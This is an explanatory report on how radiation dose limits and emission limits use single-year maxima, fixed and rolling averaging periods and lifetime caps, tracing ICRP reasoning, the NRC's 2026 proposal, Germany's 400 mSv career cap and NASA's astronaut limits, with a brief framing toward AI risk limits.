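# Averaging periods and lifetime caps in radiation and emission limits, and what they suggest for limits on AI risk

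## What do radiation dose limits and emission limits restrict, and over what periods?

Dose limits restrict the total radiation a person may receive from all regulated sources, and emission limits restrict how much pollution a plant may release, regardless of who breathes it. Both set an amount for a period, and regulators often use several periods at once: a maximum for one hour or year, a larger total for a longer period, and sometimes a total for a whole career. Most national dose limits follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent scientific body. Its limit for workers is an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 millisieverts in any single year, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. A limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe could in principle have the same structure, with the hazard rate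 (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) in place of the yearly dose.

### Effective dose

The millisievert (mSv) is a unit of effective dose, a measure of radiation exposure for the whole body. Its calculation starts from the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue, in grays (Gy). Specialists multiply this by a factor for the type of radiation: 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 20 for alpha particles, the heavy particles that plutonium and radon give off. They then multiply by a factor for the organ's share of the total harm, and add up the organs. In the notation of ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, the effective dose E is

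E = Σ w(T) × Σ w(R) × D(T,R)

where D(T,R) is the absorbed dose in organ T from radiation R, and the two w's are the organ and radiation factors. If the lungs, whose factor is 0.12, absorb one milligray from alpha particles and no other organ absorbs anything, the effective dose is 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 mSv.

For scale, natural sources give the average person roughly 2 to 3 mSv a year. A chest X-ray adds about 0.1 mSv or less, and an abdominal CT scan adds about 10 mSv. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

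Because the factors are averages over both sexes and many ages, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) treats effective dose as an approximate indicator of possible risk and no substitute for an analysis of one person's organs.

### Tissue damage and cancer risk

Radiation can kill or alter cells. A tissue that loses enough cells visibly fails, causing sterility or a drop in blood production, for example. The body replaces small losses, so each of these injuries has a threshold dose. As the dose rises above the threshold, the injury soon becomes near certain and grows more severe. The ICRP put the threshold for temporary sterility in men at about 0.15 Gy to the testes in a single exposure, and for a significant drop in blood formation at about 0.5 Gy to the bone marrow. Spreading the dose out gives the body time to repair damage, so under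 prolonged exposure the threshold for temporary sterility is about 0.4 Gy per year.

A cell that radiation alters but does not kill may turn into a cancer years later. A larger dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe. Under the linear no-threshold model, regulators assume that the probability of cancer rises in direct proportion to the total dose, and that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

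Direct evidence for a straight-line relation between dose and cancer risk exists only at fairly high doses. The main study group, about 80,000 survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, shows a statistically significant excess of cancers only above about 200 mSv, with weaker signs near 50 mSv. The ICRP had two main reasons for continuing the straight line below that. First, some cancers probably start from a single damaged cell, so a threshold would require the body's defences to succeed every time. Second, everyone already receives a natural dose, so a small extra dose moves a person only a short way along the curve, and a straight line approximates that short stretch well enough whatever the curve's full shape. The ICRP then halved the risk seen at high doses and dose rates, a correction it called somewhat arbitrary, and arrived at a 4% chance of fatal cancer per sievert for workers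 and 5% for the whole population. At the workers' rate, one millisievert adds a 1 in 25,000 chance of fatal cancer.

The linear model has opponents, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, to reconsider its reliance on it. The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It accepted that DNA repair and other cell responses complicate a straight-line extrapolation, but kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the dose an American worker may receive in a year.

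### Why doses from different years add up

If every millisievert adds the same risk k, then doses d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ add

k·d₁ + k·d₂ + … + k·dₙ = k × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

and the timing drops out. One worker may receive 20 mSv in each of five years, another 50 mSv in two years and nothing in the other three. Both end with 100 mSv and, at 4% per sievert, an extra 0.4% chance of fatal cancer. The NRC does the same sum for the public: 1 mSv a year for 70 years adds about 0.35 percentage points to a lifetime risk of dying from cancer of about 20%. It describes annual limits on cancer risk as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals", which regulators use because a lifetime total is impractical to measure.

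Adding doses together assumes more than a straight-line relation between dose and risk. Harrison and colleagues also list the assumptions that brief and prolonged exposures are equally harmful at low doses, and that radiation from outside the body is as harmful as radiation from inside it. The ICRP expected risk to rise more steeply at higher doses and dose rates, because two hits on a cell within its repair time can do more damage than two hits further apart. A squared term represents this effect. If the risk from a dose d is a·d + b·d², then 100 mSv at once carries a risk of 100a + 10,000b, while five separate doses of 20 mSv carry 100a + 2,000b. A cap on the total dose treats these two cases the same, so distinguishing them requires a short-term maximum.

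Tissue damage is a simpler reason for a short-term maximum. If a career cap of 1,000 mSv were the only limit, a worker could receive the whole dose in one day, and that dose is about twice the threshold for a drop in blood formation. This reason is weaker when the total allowed is smaller. A dose of 100 mSv of gamma rays in a day is below both of the thresholds given above, so preventing those injuries cannot by itself explain a yearly maximum as low as 50 mSv.

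American rules limit the dose to a member of the public to 1 mSv a year. They also limit the dose from external sources to 0.02 mSv in any one hour in areas open to the public. The NRC's 2026 proposal would delete the hourly limit, on the ground that a person could receive the full 1 mSv in an instant with minimal effect on safety.

### Committed dose

Radioactive material inside the body can go on irradiating it for decades. The ICRP counts the committed dose in the year of intake. This is the total dose the material will deliver over the next 50 years for an adult, or up to age 70 for a child.

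Suppose a worker breathes in plutonium dust that will deliver 10 mSv over 50 years. The employer records all 10 mSv this year and none of it in later years. If the worker has also received 35 mSv from sources outside the body this year, the year's total is 45 mSv, which leaves 5 mSv under the 50 mSv maximum. Harrison and colleagues note that this method is cautious for long-lived materials, and that for many others most of the dose arrives in the first year. The method also counts the dose in the year when someone could still have prevented the intake.

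The weighting factors used to calculate doses also change as the science does, which complicates dose records that span many years. The ICRP advises adding old and new doses without recalculating the old ones.

### What dose limits leave out

Dose limits apply to planned, controlled exposure above the natural background. They do not apply to patients, since a cap might block a scan or treatment that would do more good than harm. ICRPaedia explains that in emergencies, authorities use more flexible reference levels, and informed volunteers may exceed the normal limits to save lives.

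The boundary can look odd, because the ICRP counts cosmic radiation as part of an airline crew's working dose but does not count an ordinary passenger's dose on the same flight. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, complained of a "double standard" in which regulators control planned doses, however small, but leave alone the doses that people get from food and flights.

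Besides setting limits, the ICRP requires that an activity do more good than harm, and that operators then keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The limits are a backstop for individuals whom those two requirements fail to protect. The ICRP considered it a mistake to treat them as a line between safe and dangerous doses. ALARA follows naturally from the linear model, in which every millisievert carries some risk and is therefore worth avoiding if people can reasonably do so.

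The United States is moving away from this arrangement. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC's proposal would keep its main dose limits and replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which stricter precautions begin at set doses below the limit. Under planned NRC guidance, a company could decline a protective measure that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids (one person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten). The NRC says operators and inspectors had often applied ALARA with no reasonable stopping point. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model while proposing to abandon the principle based on it. Without ALARA, more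 protection would depend on the limits.

### Emission limits

An emission limit restricts the mass of pollutant that a plant may release per hour, month or year. Hourly limits restrict the peaks that people nearby would breathe, while annual limits restrict the total. Plant owners often ask for an annual limit.

American air pollution law places heavier requirements on large ("major") sources. It measures size by potential to emit, the most a plant could release in a year given its design and its enforceable permit restrictions. A boiler that can release 30 pounds of a pollutant an hour would release about 131 tons if it ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, above the 100-ton threshold that applies to many pollutants. If its owner accepts a permit limit of 95 tons a year, the boiler falls below the threshold but can run at full rate for only about 6,300 hours a year.

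Regulators express limits on radioactive releases as a dose. Operators calculate the dose their releases would give a hypothetical person whose diet, location and habits lead to the highest exposure. For many licensees, the NRC currently limits this dose to 0.1 mSv a year for releases to air, and its 2026 proposal would raise the limit to 0.25 mSv.

### Fixed, rolling and cumulative limits

Suppose a worker receives the doses in the second column below, in mSv. The other columns show three ways of keeping count.

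| Year | Dose | Fixed five-year count | Latest five years | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 125 | 135 |
| 7 | 25 | 70 | 140 | 160 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 145 | 170 |
| 9 | 5 | 85 | 130 | 175 |
| 10 | 10 | 95 | 95 | 185 |

A single-period maximum caps the amount allowed in each short period within a longer one. The worker never exceeds a maximum of 50 mSv a year, since the dose in the worst years is 45 mSv.

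A fixed period has set start and end dates, and the running total returns to zero at the end. The ICRP's "defined periods of 5 years" are fixed periods. If the limit is 100 mSv per period, a worker who receives 90 mSv in one period and 95 mSv in the next stays within it both times.

With a rolling period, every run of five consecutive years must meet the limit. Under this rule, the same worker exceeds a 100 mSv limit at the end of year 6 and stays above it until year 10, when the five-year window no longer includes both of the worker's highest-dose years.

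A cumulative cap applies to a total that never resets. Under a hypothetical cap of 150 mSv, the worker exceeds the cap in year 7 and stays over it, however low the later doses are. Germany caps occupational dose at 400 mSv over a working life, and NASA limits its astronauts to 600 mSv over a career.

American rules also set a lifetime cap on dose from "planned special exposures", which let a worker exceed the annual limit in exceptional circumstances. The NRC's 2026 proposal would add an easier way to exceed that limit, based on a rolling count. A worker could use allowance left over from the previous four years to receive up to 100 mSv in the current year.

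| Who or what | Limit | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, ICRP | 50 mSv in any year | Single-period maximum |
| Workers, ICRP | 100 mSv in five years | Fixed period |
| Public, ICRP | 1 mSv in a year | Fixed period; in special cases a five-year average |
| Workers, United States | 50 mSv in a year | Fixed period |
| Workers, NRC's 2026 proposal | 250 mSv in five years, at most 100 mSv in one | Rolling period with a single-period maximum |
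| Planned special exposures, United States | 250 mSv over a lifetime, on top of ordinary dose | Cumulative cap |
| Workers, Germany | 400 mSv over a working life | Cumulative cap |
| Astronauts, NASA | 600 mSv over a career | Cumulative cap |
| Plants with US air permits | Tons in any twelve consecutive months, often with an hourly limit | Rolling period, often with a single-period maximum |

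## Why does the ICRP allow 100 mSv in five years but only 50 mSv in one?

In 1990 the ICRP judged that a worker should receive no more than about 1,000 mSv, or 1 sievert (Sv), over a working life. A limit of 100 mSv in every five years keeps the total within that. The ICRP already had an annual limit of 50 mSv and kept it as the maximum for any single year, which stops an employer from giving a worker five years' allowance in one. Before adopting the five-year period, the ICRP had tried a cumulative limit that rose throughout a career, and then a separate limit for each year.

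### The age formula of the 1950s

The ICRP set its first limits over very short periods, per day in 1934 and per week in 1950, mainly to prevent injuries that a doctor could see. Expressed as a yearly dose, the limit fell by a factor of about three between 1934 and 1950, according to the ICRP, and by another factor of three by 1958, when it reached the equivalent of 50 mSv. The yearly equivalent was therefore roughly 450 mSv in 1934 and 150 mSv in 1950.

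Later the ICRP also wanted to limit cancer and inherited damage. If those harms depend on the total dose, a day or a week has no special importance, and the 1958 recommendations capped the total. The most that a worker of age N could have received since turning 18 was

D = 5 × (N − 18) rem

which is 50 mSv for each year of adult life. A second rule allowed no more than 3 rem (30 mSv) in any 13 consecutive weeks, so a worker with allowance to spare could receive about 120 mSv in a year.

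At age 30 the formula allows a total of 5 × 12 = 60 rem, or 600 mSv. A 30-year-old who has received 50 mSv every year since 18 can receive only the 50 mSv that the coming year adds. One who has averaged 20 mSv a year has received 240 mSv and has 360 mSv left. Someone who has never worked with radiation has the full 600 mSv left. That person could receive 120 mSv a year for eight years, reaching 960 mSv at age 38, when the formula allows 1,000 mSv.

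Unused allowance therefore never expired, and workers gained allowance even for years they spent in a different job. The rule also required a complete dose history for each worker to calculate the remaining allowance. American regulators adopted the same formula and kept it until they revised their rules in 1991.

### One year, with no credit

In 1977 the ICRP replaced the formula with a limit of 50 mSv in each year, with no credit for low doses in earlier years. Both rules allow the same total between the ages of 18 and 65, which is 47 × 50 = 2,350 mSv, but the most a worker could receive in one year fell from about 120 mSv to 50 mSv. A worker who received 10 mSv one year and 60 mSv the next now exceeded the limit, even though 50 mSv in both years, a larger total, was allowed.

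The ICRP chose the 50 mSv limit by comparing radiation work with industries that had good safety records, where accidents killed no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 each year. It assumed that the average radiation worker would receive a tenth of the limit, or 5 mSv. In 1977 the ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer at about 1.25% per sievert, so 5 mSv would add a risk of 0.6 in 10,000, within the range for those industries. Longer study of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, and new calculations of their doses, later raised the estimate to 4% per sievert, which puts the added risk from 5 mSv at 2 in 10,000.

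By 1990 the ICRP no longer trusted the method, so it did not repeat the comparison with the new estimate and lower the limit until it matched again. It objected that safety standards differ between countries and change over time, and that accident rates are averages for an industry, while a dose limit protects an individual. It also saw little reason to believe that society expects the same level of safety from every industry. Finally, the comparison had counted only deaths. Including injuries and illnesses that people survive would have made radiation work look better, which would have supported a looser limit.

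### Four test doses

In 1990 the ICRP derived its dose limits by asking at what dose people would widely regard the consequences for an individual worker as unacceptable. It called a dose "unacceptable" if no reasonable argument could justify it in normal operation, "tolerable" if people would not welcome it but could reasonably put up with it, and "acceptable" if it needed no further reduction. A dose limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable. That boundary depends on the activity. The ICRP gave space missions as an example where people might tolerate a higher dose, because the only way to avoid it is not to go.

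The ICRP then calculated, for each of four doses, what would happen to workers who received that dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Dose received every year for 47 years | 10 mSv | 20 mSv | 30 mSv | 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate total dose | 0.5 Sv | 1.0 Sv | 1.4 Sv | 2.4 Sv |
| Chance of dying from the radiation | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Allowance for non-fatal cancers | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
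| Allowance for inherited disorders | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Combined harm (rounded) | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Years of life lost by a worker who dies this way | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average loss of life expectancy at age 18, in years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The two allowances are for harms other than death, expressed as an equivalent number of deaths based on their severity and the years of life lost or impaired. Each allowance is about a fifth of the chance of death and is added to it.

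The years lost per death are the same in every column because a larger dose makes a fatal cancer more likely but does not make it occur earlier. The bottom row multiplies the 13 years by the chance of death, so 3.6% gives about 0.5 years and 8.6% gives about 1.1 years. These deaths are most common at about age 78 if radiation multiplies a person's natural cancer risk, which rises steeply with age. If radiation instead adds a fixed amount to that risk, the deaths peak at about 68, and each shortens life by closer to 20 years.

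The ICRP had decided in advance that no single measure should settle the matter. It calculated that 50 mSv a year, the highest dose it considered, would raise a worker's chance of dying at each age by a small amount compared with the ordinary difference between men and women. But it gave more weight to the loss of more than a year of life expectancy and to the chance, above 8%, that the job would cause the worker's death. It thought many people would find those figures excessive, especially in new occupations, which "should therefore be setting an example".

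The ICRP concluded from this that the limits should keep the dose over a full working life below about 1 Sv, received fairly evenly, and that workers should only rarely come near that figure, which corresponds to the 20 mSv column. Every harm in the table rises smoothly from one column to the next, so there is no natural stopping point at 20 mSv. The ICRP called its approach "inevitably subjective" and accepted that other societies might judge the same harms differently.

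The table also uses the 1977 data to estimate the risk at 50 mSv a year, giving a 2.9% chance of death and a loss of 0.3 to 0.5 years of life expectancy. These figures are close to the 1990 figures for 20 mSv a year, so the estimated risk at the new limit was about the same as the 1977 data implied for the old one. The ICRP said it had not used the 1977 figures to choose the new limit, so the match may be a coincidence.

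### Why five years

The most direct way to apply the judgement would have been to cap the career dose at 1 Sv. The ICRP rejected this, partly because it was hard to decide what should happen to workers who exceeded the cap. A strict limit of 20 mSv a year would also have kept the total below 1 Sv, but the ICRP considered the one-year system "very inflexible". A worker who received 5 mSv in most years would exceed the limit if one major repair added 25 mSv.

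Averaging over many years would solve that problem and create another. The ICRP warned that people could misuse a long period by taking large doses near the start "in the expectation, not always realised, of smaller doses later in the period". Suppose the limit were 200 mSv in ten years, with no annual maximum. An employer could give a worker 150 mSv in the first year and plan to hold the worker to 50 mSv over the next nine. If the plant needed another large repair in year three, the employer could not undo the early dose and would have to break the limit, find someone else or postpone the work.

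The ICRP also objected that if a limit applied only to the average over many years, owners could build plants with less protection and rely on managers to rotate staff and reschedule jobs. It wanted plants to control doses mainly through their design, and a low limit for every year requires designers to provide enough shielding and remote handling for workers to stay within it.

The ICRP compromised on a five-year total with an annual maximum. It expected this to have some of the same practical problems as a lifetime cap, but much milder ones. It left national regulators to define the period, for example as fixed blocks of five calendar years. With fixed blocks, a worker can receive at most 1,000 mSv over a working life of 47 years, which keeps the total within the 1 Sv judgement without anyone having to add up a career's doses.

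The single-year maximum limits how much dose a worker can accumulate early in a five-year block. A worker can still receive 50 mSv in each of the first two years, but must then receive none for the remaining three.

The ICRP gave no separate risk calculation for the 50 mSv limit. It described the arrangement as "retaining an annual limit" above the long-run average, and 50 mSv was already its annual limit. It did check whether the new limits would prevent tissue damage, and found that they would for almost every organ, even in someone exposed at the limit for long periods. It set separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye. It also concluded that if a woman did not yet know she was pregnant, a dose within the limits would not cause injuries such as serious intellectual disability in her child, however unevenly the dose was spread over time.

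Several smaller provisions show how the ICRP meant the compromise to work:

- Engineers and managers who plan a job or a plant should plan for no more than 20 mSv a year. The room between 20 and 50 mSv is for operations that turn out differently from the plan, which partly answers the worry about design.
- For workers on short contracts, regulators might use an averaging period no longer than the contract. Someone hired for one year would then be held to 20 mSv.
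- If a worker exceeds a limit, the regulator should examine the plant's design and operation. The ICRP saw no need to restrict the worker's dose in the next period to make up for it.
- Regulators could let existing plants use higher limits temporarily, because owners cannot quickly rebuild them.

The ICRP also began counting doses from minor mishaps, and from maintenance that the designers had not foreseen, toward the limits. It described this as a significant tightening, apart from any change in the numbers.

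The ICRP allowed public doses to be averaged over five years in special cases because harm depends on the total dose over many years, and tying every control rigidly to a single year would be "unduly restrictive".

### A limit is not a target

According to the ICRP, people into the 1950s tended to treat compliance with the dose limit as proof that protection was good enough. They had already been advised to keep doses as low as possible, but few deliberately applied that advice. The 1990 recommendations say that the limit "is not to be seen as a target". The limit marks the point where regular, deliberate, prolonged exposure is only just tolerable. A plant whose workers all received 20 mSv every year would comply with it, but each worker would have a 1 in 28 chance of dying from the radiation, according to the ICRP's table.

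### The limits since 1990

The ICRP reviewed its whole system in 2007 and kept the dose limits, concluding that they "continue to provide an appropriate level of protection" (quoted in ICRPaedia). The European Union uses the same limits, 100 mSv over five consecutive years and 50 mSv in any one year, according to *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology*, a joint European and American guideline for doctors who operate using live X-ray images.

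The main change since then concerns the lens of the eye, where radiation can cause cataracts. In 1990 the ICRP believed that a worker's vision would suffer only if the lens received more than 150 mSv a year, so it set the limit there. In 2011 it lowered its estimate of the threshold to a total of 0.5 Gy, which is 500 mSv for X-rays and gamma rays. It cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year, the same form as the limit for the whole body.

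A worker exposed at the old limit would pass the 500 mSv threshold in the fourth year. At the new average of 20 mSv a year, reaching it would take 25 years, which is still well short of a full career. If damage to the lens accumulates over a whole working life, the five-year limit delays when a worker reaches the threshold but does not guarantee that the worker stays below it.

The United States still allows 150 mSv a year to the lens of the eye. The NRC considers the newer findings preliminary and notes that 150 mSv is less than half of the ICRP's new threshold. That comparison is reassuring about a single year, but is little help in judging the risk to a worker who receives 150 mSv year after year. In 2016, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which Congress chartered to give independent scientific advice, recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year.

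### Why the United States kept the annual limit

American workers may receive 50 mSv every year, with no five-year average. Over five years that allows 250 mSv, two and a half times the ICRP's limit. Over 47 years it allows 2,350 mSv, the total that the ICRP found excessive.

Timing was part of the reason the NRC did not adopt the ICRP's new limit for workers. The NRC spent the 1980s preparing a major revision of its rules, which mostly followed the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, and issued it in 1991, just as the ICRP published the new ones. The NRC had time to adopt the new limit for the public, which the ICRP had first published in 1985, but it declined to lower the limit for workers, citing its regulatory experience. By the NRC's account, the 1991 limit made a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries, a kind of comparison the ICRP had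 just given up.

In 2008 NRC staff recommended bringing the agency's rules into line with the ICRP's latest advice. In 2012 the commissioners approved work on new methods of calculating doses, but refused to let the staff prepare a case for a lower worker limit. A public consultation in 2014 drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because of doubts that the safety benefits would justify the cost, and the NRC abandoned it in 2016. In 2021 the NRC also rejected three petitions whose proposals included raising the worker limit to 100 mSv a year.

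The choice matters less in practice than the totals suggest, because workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit, according to the NRC. It affects the few workers with high doses, such as those who do maintenance inside reactors.

A version of the age formula is also still found in American advice. *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology* lists a cumulative US limit of 10 mSv times the worker's age. At age 30 that is 300 mSv, half of what the 1950s formula allowed. The NRC's rules contain no such limit.

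### Where the reviews stand in late 2026

The ICRP is again revising its general recommendations. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* says only that the work will take several years, while *Evaluation of relative biological effectiveness for diseases of the circulatory system* says the new recommendations are expected in the next decade. Dose limits are part of the discussion. ICRP (2026) mentions a working party on them in its summary of an April meeting of its committee on radiation's health effects. According to the *Evaluation* paper, the ICRP has already decided to express its limits for tissue damage as absorbed dose, in grays, because the factors it uses to compare types of radiation were designed for cancer.

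The American revision is much closer to completion. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, shows the final rule due on 17 February 2027.

When the NRC announced the proposal, its chair, Ho Nieh, said that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". Others wanted the limits raised or lowered. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, had recommended higher limits for workers and the public a year earlier. The NCRP's president, Kathryn Higley, told Fortune (2026) that one concern about the proposal was that it kept the worker limit at 50 mSv.

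The proposal would keep the 50 mSv figure but add a rolling five-year allowance, which the NRC calls a "planned occupational dose limit extension". The allowance would bring back the credit for earlier low doses that the ICRP abolished in 1977. An employer would calculate the unused allowance by subtracting the worker's doses in the current year and the previous four from 250 mSv.

A worker who had received 10, 10, 5 and 20 mSv in the previous four years, and nothing yet this year, would have 205 mSv of the five-year total left and could receive the full 100 mSv that the proposal allows in one year. The five-year total would reduce that figure only for someone who had received more than 150 mSv in the previous four years. Since so few workers come near the limits, the annual maximum would nearly always be the limit that restricted a worker's dose. That maximum is twice what the ICRP allows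 in one year and as much as it allows in five. As the NRC describes the calculation, a new recruit with no earlier dose would have the whole 250 mSv available, much as a newcomer aged 30 had 600 mSv under the age formula.

The NRC argues that a worker whose past doses were low has run less risk than the limit assumes, and can safely use the difference later. No employer has used the existing procedure, the planned special exposure, since its introduction in 1991, and the NRC attributes this to the paperwork. Under the new procedure, the employer would have to approve the dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker the expected dose and its risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. The ICRP's 1990 assurance about undeclared pregnancies applied to limits that allow no more than 50 mSv in a year.

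The proposal largely avoids the danger of early accumulation that the ICRP described in 1990, because the credit comes from low doses a worker has already had, not from an employer's promise of low doses to come. The ICRP's concern about design applies more strongly. The NRC says that employers who expect a job to push someone over 50 mSv now install extra shielding or divide the work among more people, and it considers the cost and delay of these measures out of proportion to the risk. With the extension, an employer could leave out the shielding and let one worker take the dose.

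## What does a lifetime dose cap add, and what happens when it is used up?

A lifetime cap stops a worker from receiving the maximum annual dose year after year. By age 65, a worker could receive a total of 2,350 mSv under the American annual limit, but only 650 mSv under the lifetime guideline of the NCRP, the American advisory council. Germany caps lifetime dose by law at 400 mSv, and NASA caps it at 600 mSv.

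People can sometimes receive more radiation after reaching one of these caps. A German worker who has received 400 mSv can still receive up to 10 mSv a year with official permission and written consent, and NASA can waive its limit for a particular mission.

### The NCRP's guideline of 10 mSv per year of age

The NCRP recommends that a worker receive no more than 50 mSv in any year, and no more than 10 mSv times the worker's age over a career. It introduced the lifetime limit in the 1990s in *Limitation of Exposure to Ionizing Radiation* and repeated both figures in 2018, according to *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), the National Academies' review of NASA's limits.

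The age formula of the 1950s counted from 18, but the NCRP's guideline counts from birth, so a recruit aged 18 starts with an allowance of 180 mSv. If the recruit then receives 50 mSv a year, the total reaches the guideline after t years, where

50 × t = 10 × (18 + t)

This gives t = 4.5. At age 22.5, the worker has received 225 mSv and has no allowance left. The guideline keeps rising by 10 mSv a year, so the worker can continue working and receive up to a fifth of the annual limit each year.

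The table shows when a worker who starts at 18 and receives the same dose every year would reach three totals. It ignores any annual limit that would forbid the dose.

| Dose every year | NCRP guideline | 400 mSv (Germany) | 1,000 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | Never | After 40 years | Never |
| 20 mSv | After 18 years, at 360 mSv | After 20 years | Never (940 mSv by age 65) |
| 30 mSv | After 9 years, at 270 mSv | After about 13 years | After about 33 years |
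| 50 mSv | After 4.5 years, at 225 mSv | After 8 years | After 20 years |

Like the ICRP, the NCRP had a career total of about 1 Sv in mind. But it kept the annual limit at 50 mSv without a five-year average, so it needed a second limit to control the total. It expected the two limits, together with efforts to reduce doses below them, to keep lifetime doses "well below 1 Sv".

The guideline gives people who start late a larger initial allowance. Someone who begins radiation work at 40 has 400 mSv available, and can receive 50 mSv a year for ten years before running out. A biological argument for this is that the risk from a given dose falls with age. But the allowance depends only on age, so it grows even in years when a person does no radiation work.

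In 2012 the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation protection specialists, answered a question about a worker who receives 30 mSv every year from age 18 to 65. The total is 1,410 mSv, more than twice the NCRP's figure for a 65-year-old, though each year's dose is within the legal limit. To follow the NCRP's guideline, the worker would have had to drop to 10 mSv a year at age 27. The Society added that ALARA, which the NRC now proposes to drop, might rule out such a career.

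### Germany's cap of 400 mSv

German law limits the sum of a worker's effective doses from all calendar years to 400 mSv (gesetze.legal's *Grenzwert für die Berufslebensdosis* reproduces the provision in full). Once a worker reaches the limit, the authority may allow further exposure of up to 10 mSv in a calendar year, but it must consult a doctor authorised for this work, and the worker must consent in writing.

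Germany also restricts how quickly a worker can reach the cap. The ordinary limit is 20 mSv a year. The authority can allow 50 mSv in an individual case, but the worker may then receive no more than 100 mSv in five consecutive years, according to Sobetzko and Maushart's guide, published by Haufe. A worker who receives 20 mSv every year from 18 reaches the cap at 38. If the authority and the worker agree each time, the worker can then receive 10 mSv a year until 65. This adds 270 mSv, for a total of 670 mSv, which is close to the NCRP's 650 mSv.

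Germany added a career dose cap to avoid lowering its annual limit, according to *Von der Aushöhlung des Grenzwertes „Berufslebensdosis“* (2001), a hostile comment on a draft revision of the regulations by the Gesellschaft für Strahlenschutz, a German radiation protection society. By its account, the government knew by 1989 that risk estimates were rising and that dose limits would have to fall, but it did not want to lower the annual limit before its European partners did or cast doubt on its earlier assurances. This is a critic's reading of the government's motives.

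The 1989 regulations let people who had exceeded the cap, or would do so by the end of 1995, keep working until then at up to 10 mSv a year. The 2001 draft made this temporary arrangement permanent. It also cut the annual limit from 50 to 20 mSv, so the 10 mSv allowance went from a fifth of the annual limit to half.

The draft left the cap at 400 mSv. In 1989 a worker could reach it after eight years at the annual limit, and under the new limit it would take twenty. The society wanted to cut the cap in the same proportion, to 160 mSv. The lower annual limit does not clearly justify this cut, because it does not make a given lifetime dose any more harmful. And if the government introduced the cap because of the higher risk estimates, as the society says, the cap already took some account of them.

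The cap caused the most trouble at Wismut, a state-owned company that had mined uranium in East Germany, where the law had no career limit. East German rules stayed in force at its sites after reunification. By 2001 more than 300 of its current employees had clearly exceeded 400 mSv, some by about a factor of two. The Gesellschaft für Strahlenschutz wrote that probably hardly anyone in the western states had reached the cap. The draft allowed the Wismut workers another five years at up to 10 mSv a year. This required a doctor's involvement and the worker's written consent, but not the authority's approval.

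The society objected that a doctor can find an illness that rules out further exposure, but no examination can show that more radiation will be harmless. It suspected that Wismut could more or less extort signatures by threatening dismissal. It also asked whether the industry's accident insurer would still pay for a cancer if the worker had signed. The document reports no case of extorted consent or refused payment, but both concerns apply wherever a worker must choose between consenting and losing a job.

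Some of the difficulty came from applying a new cap to doses people had already received. When the ICRP introduced its five-year period, it said it did not expect regulators to apply the period retrospectively. But a cap meant to limit lifetime risk can hardly leave out earlier doses, so some people will always be over it when it is introduced.

### NASA's career limit

The career limit matters more for astronauts than a lifetime cap does for workers on Earth, because it is NASA's main control on cancer risk. NASA's short-term limits exist to prevent acute radiation sickness that could disrupt a mission, for example after a burst of particles from the Sun. For missions in low Earth orbit, these short-term limits have been several times higher than the annual limits for workers on the ground, according to the National Academies.

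The first limit was very high, at 4,000 mSv. A National Academies committee proposed it in 1970, when all astronauts were men, typically in their thirties. The committee expected a dose of about that size to double a person's natural chance of cancer between the ages of 35 and 55. NASA used this limit until 1989.

In that year the NCRP recommended limiting the risk of exposure-induced death, the chance that a person will eventually die of a cancer caused by the radiation. It chose a limit of 3% by comparison with farming, construction and similar "less safe" occupations, where the lifetime risk of a fatal accident was then between 2% and 5%. It did not use the most dangerous occupations as the comparison, because astronauts face many risks besides radiation. NASA has applied the 3% limit since 1995.

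By 2000 the NCRP said the comparison was no longer viable, because work on the ground had become much safer. The National Academies committee that reviewed the limit in 2021 noted that the risk of fatal injury in hazardous occupations was more than ten times lower than 3%, though it cautioned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The committee took 3% as given because NASA had not asked it to review the number, but it recommended that NASA examine soon whether 3% was still valid.

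Estimates of cancer risk from space radiation are very uncertain, so NASA applied the 3% limit to the 97.5th percentile of the estimates, which is close to the worst plausible case. In practice this kept the central estimate to about 1%.

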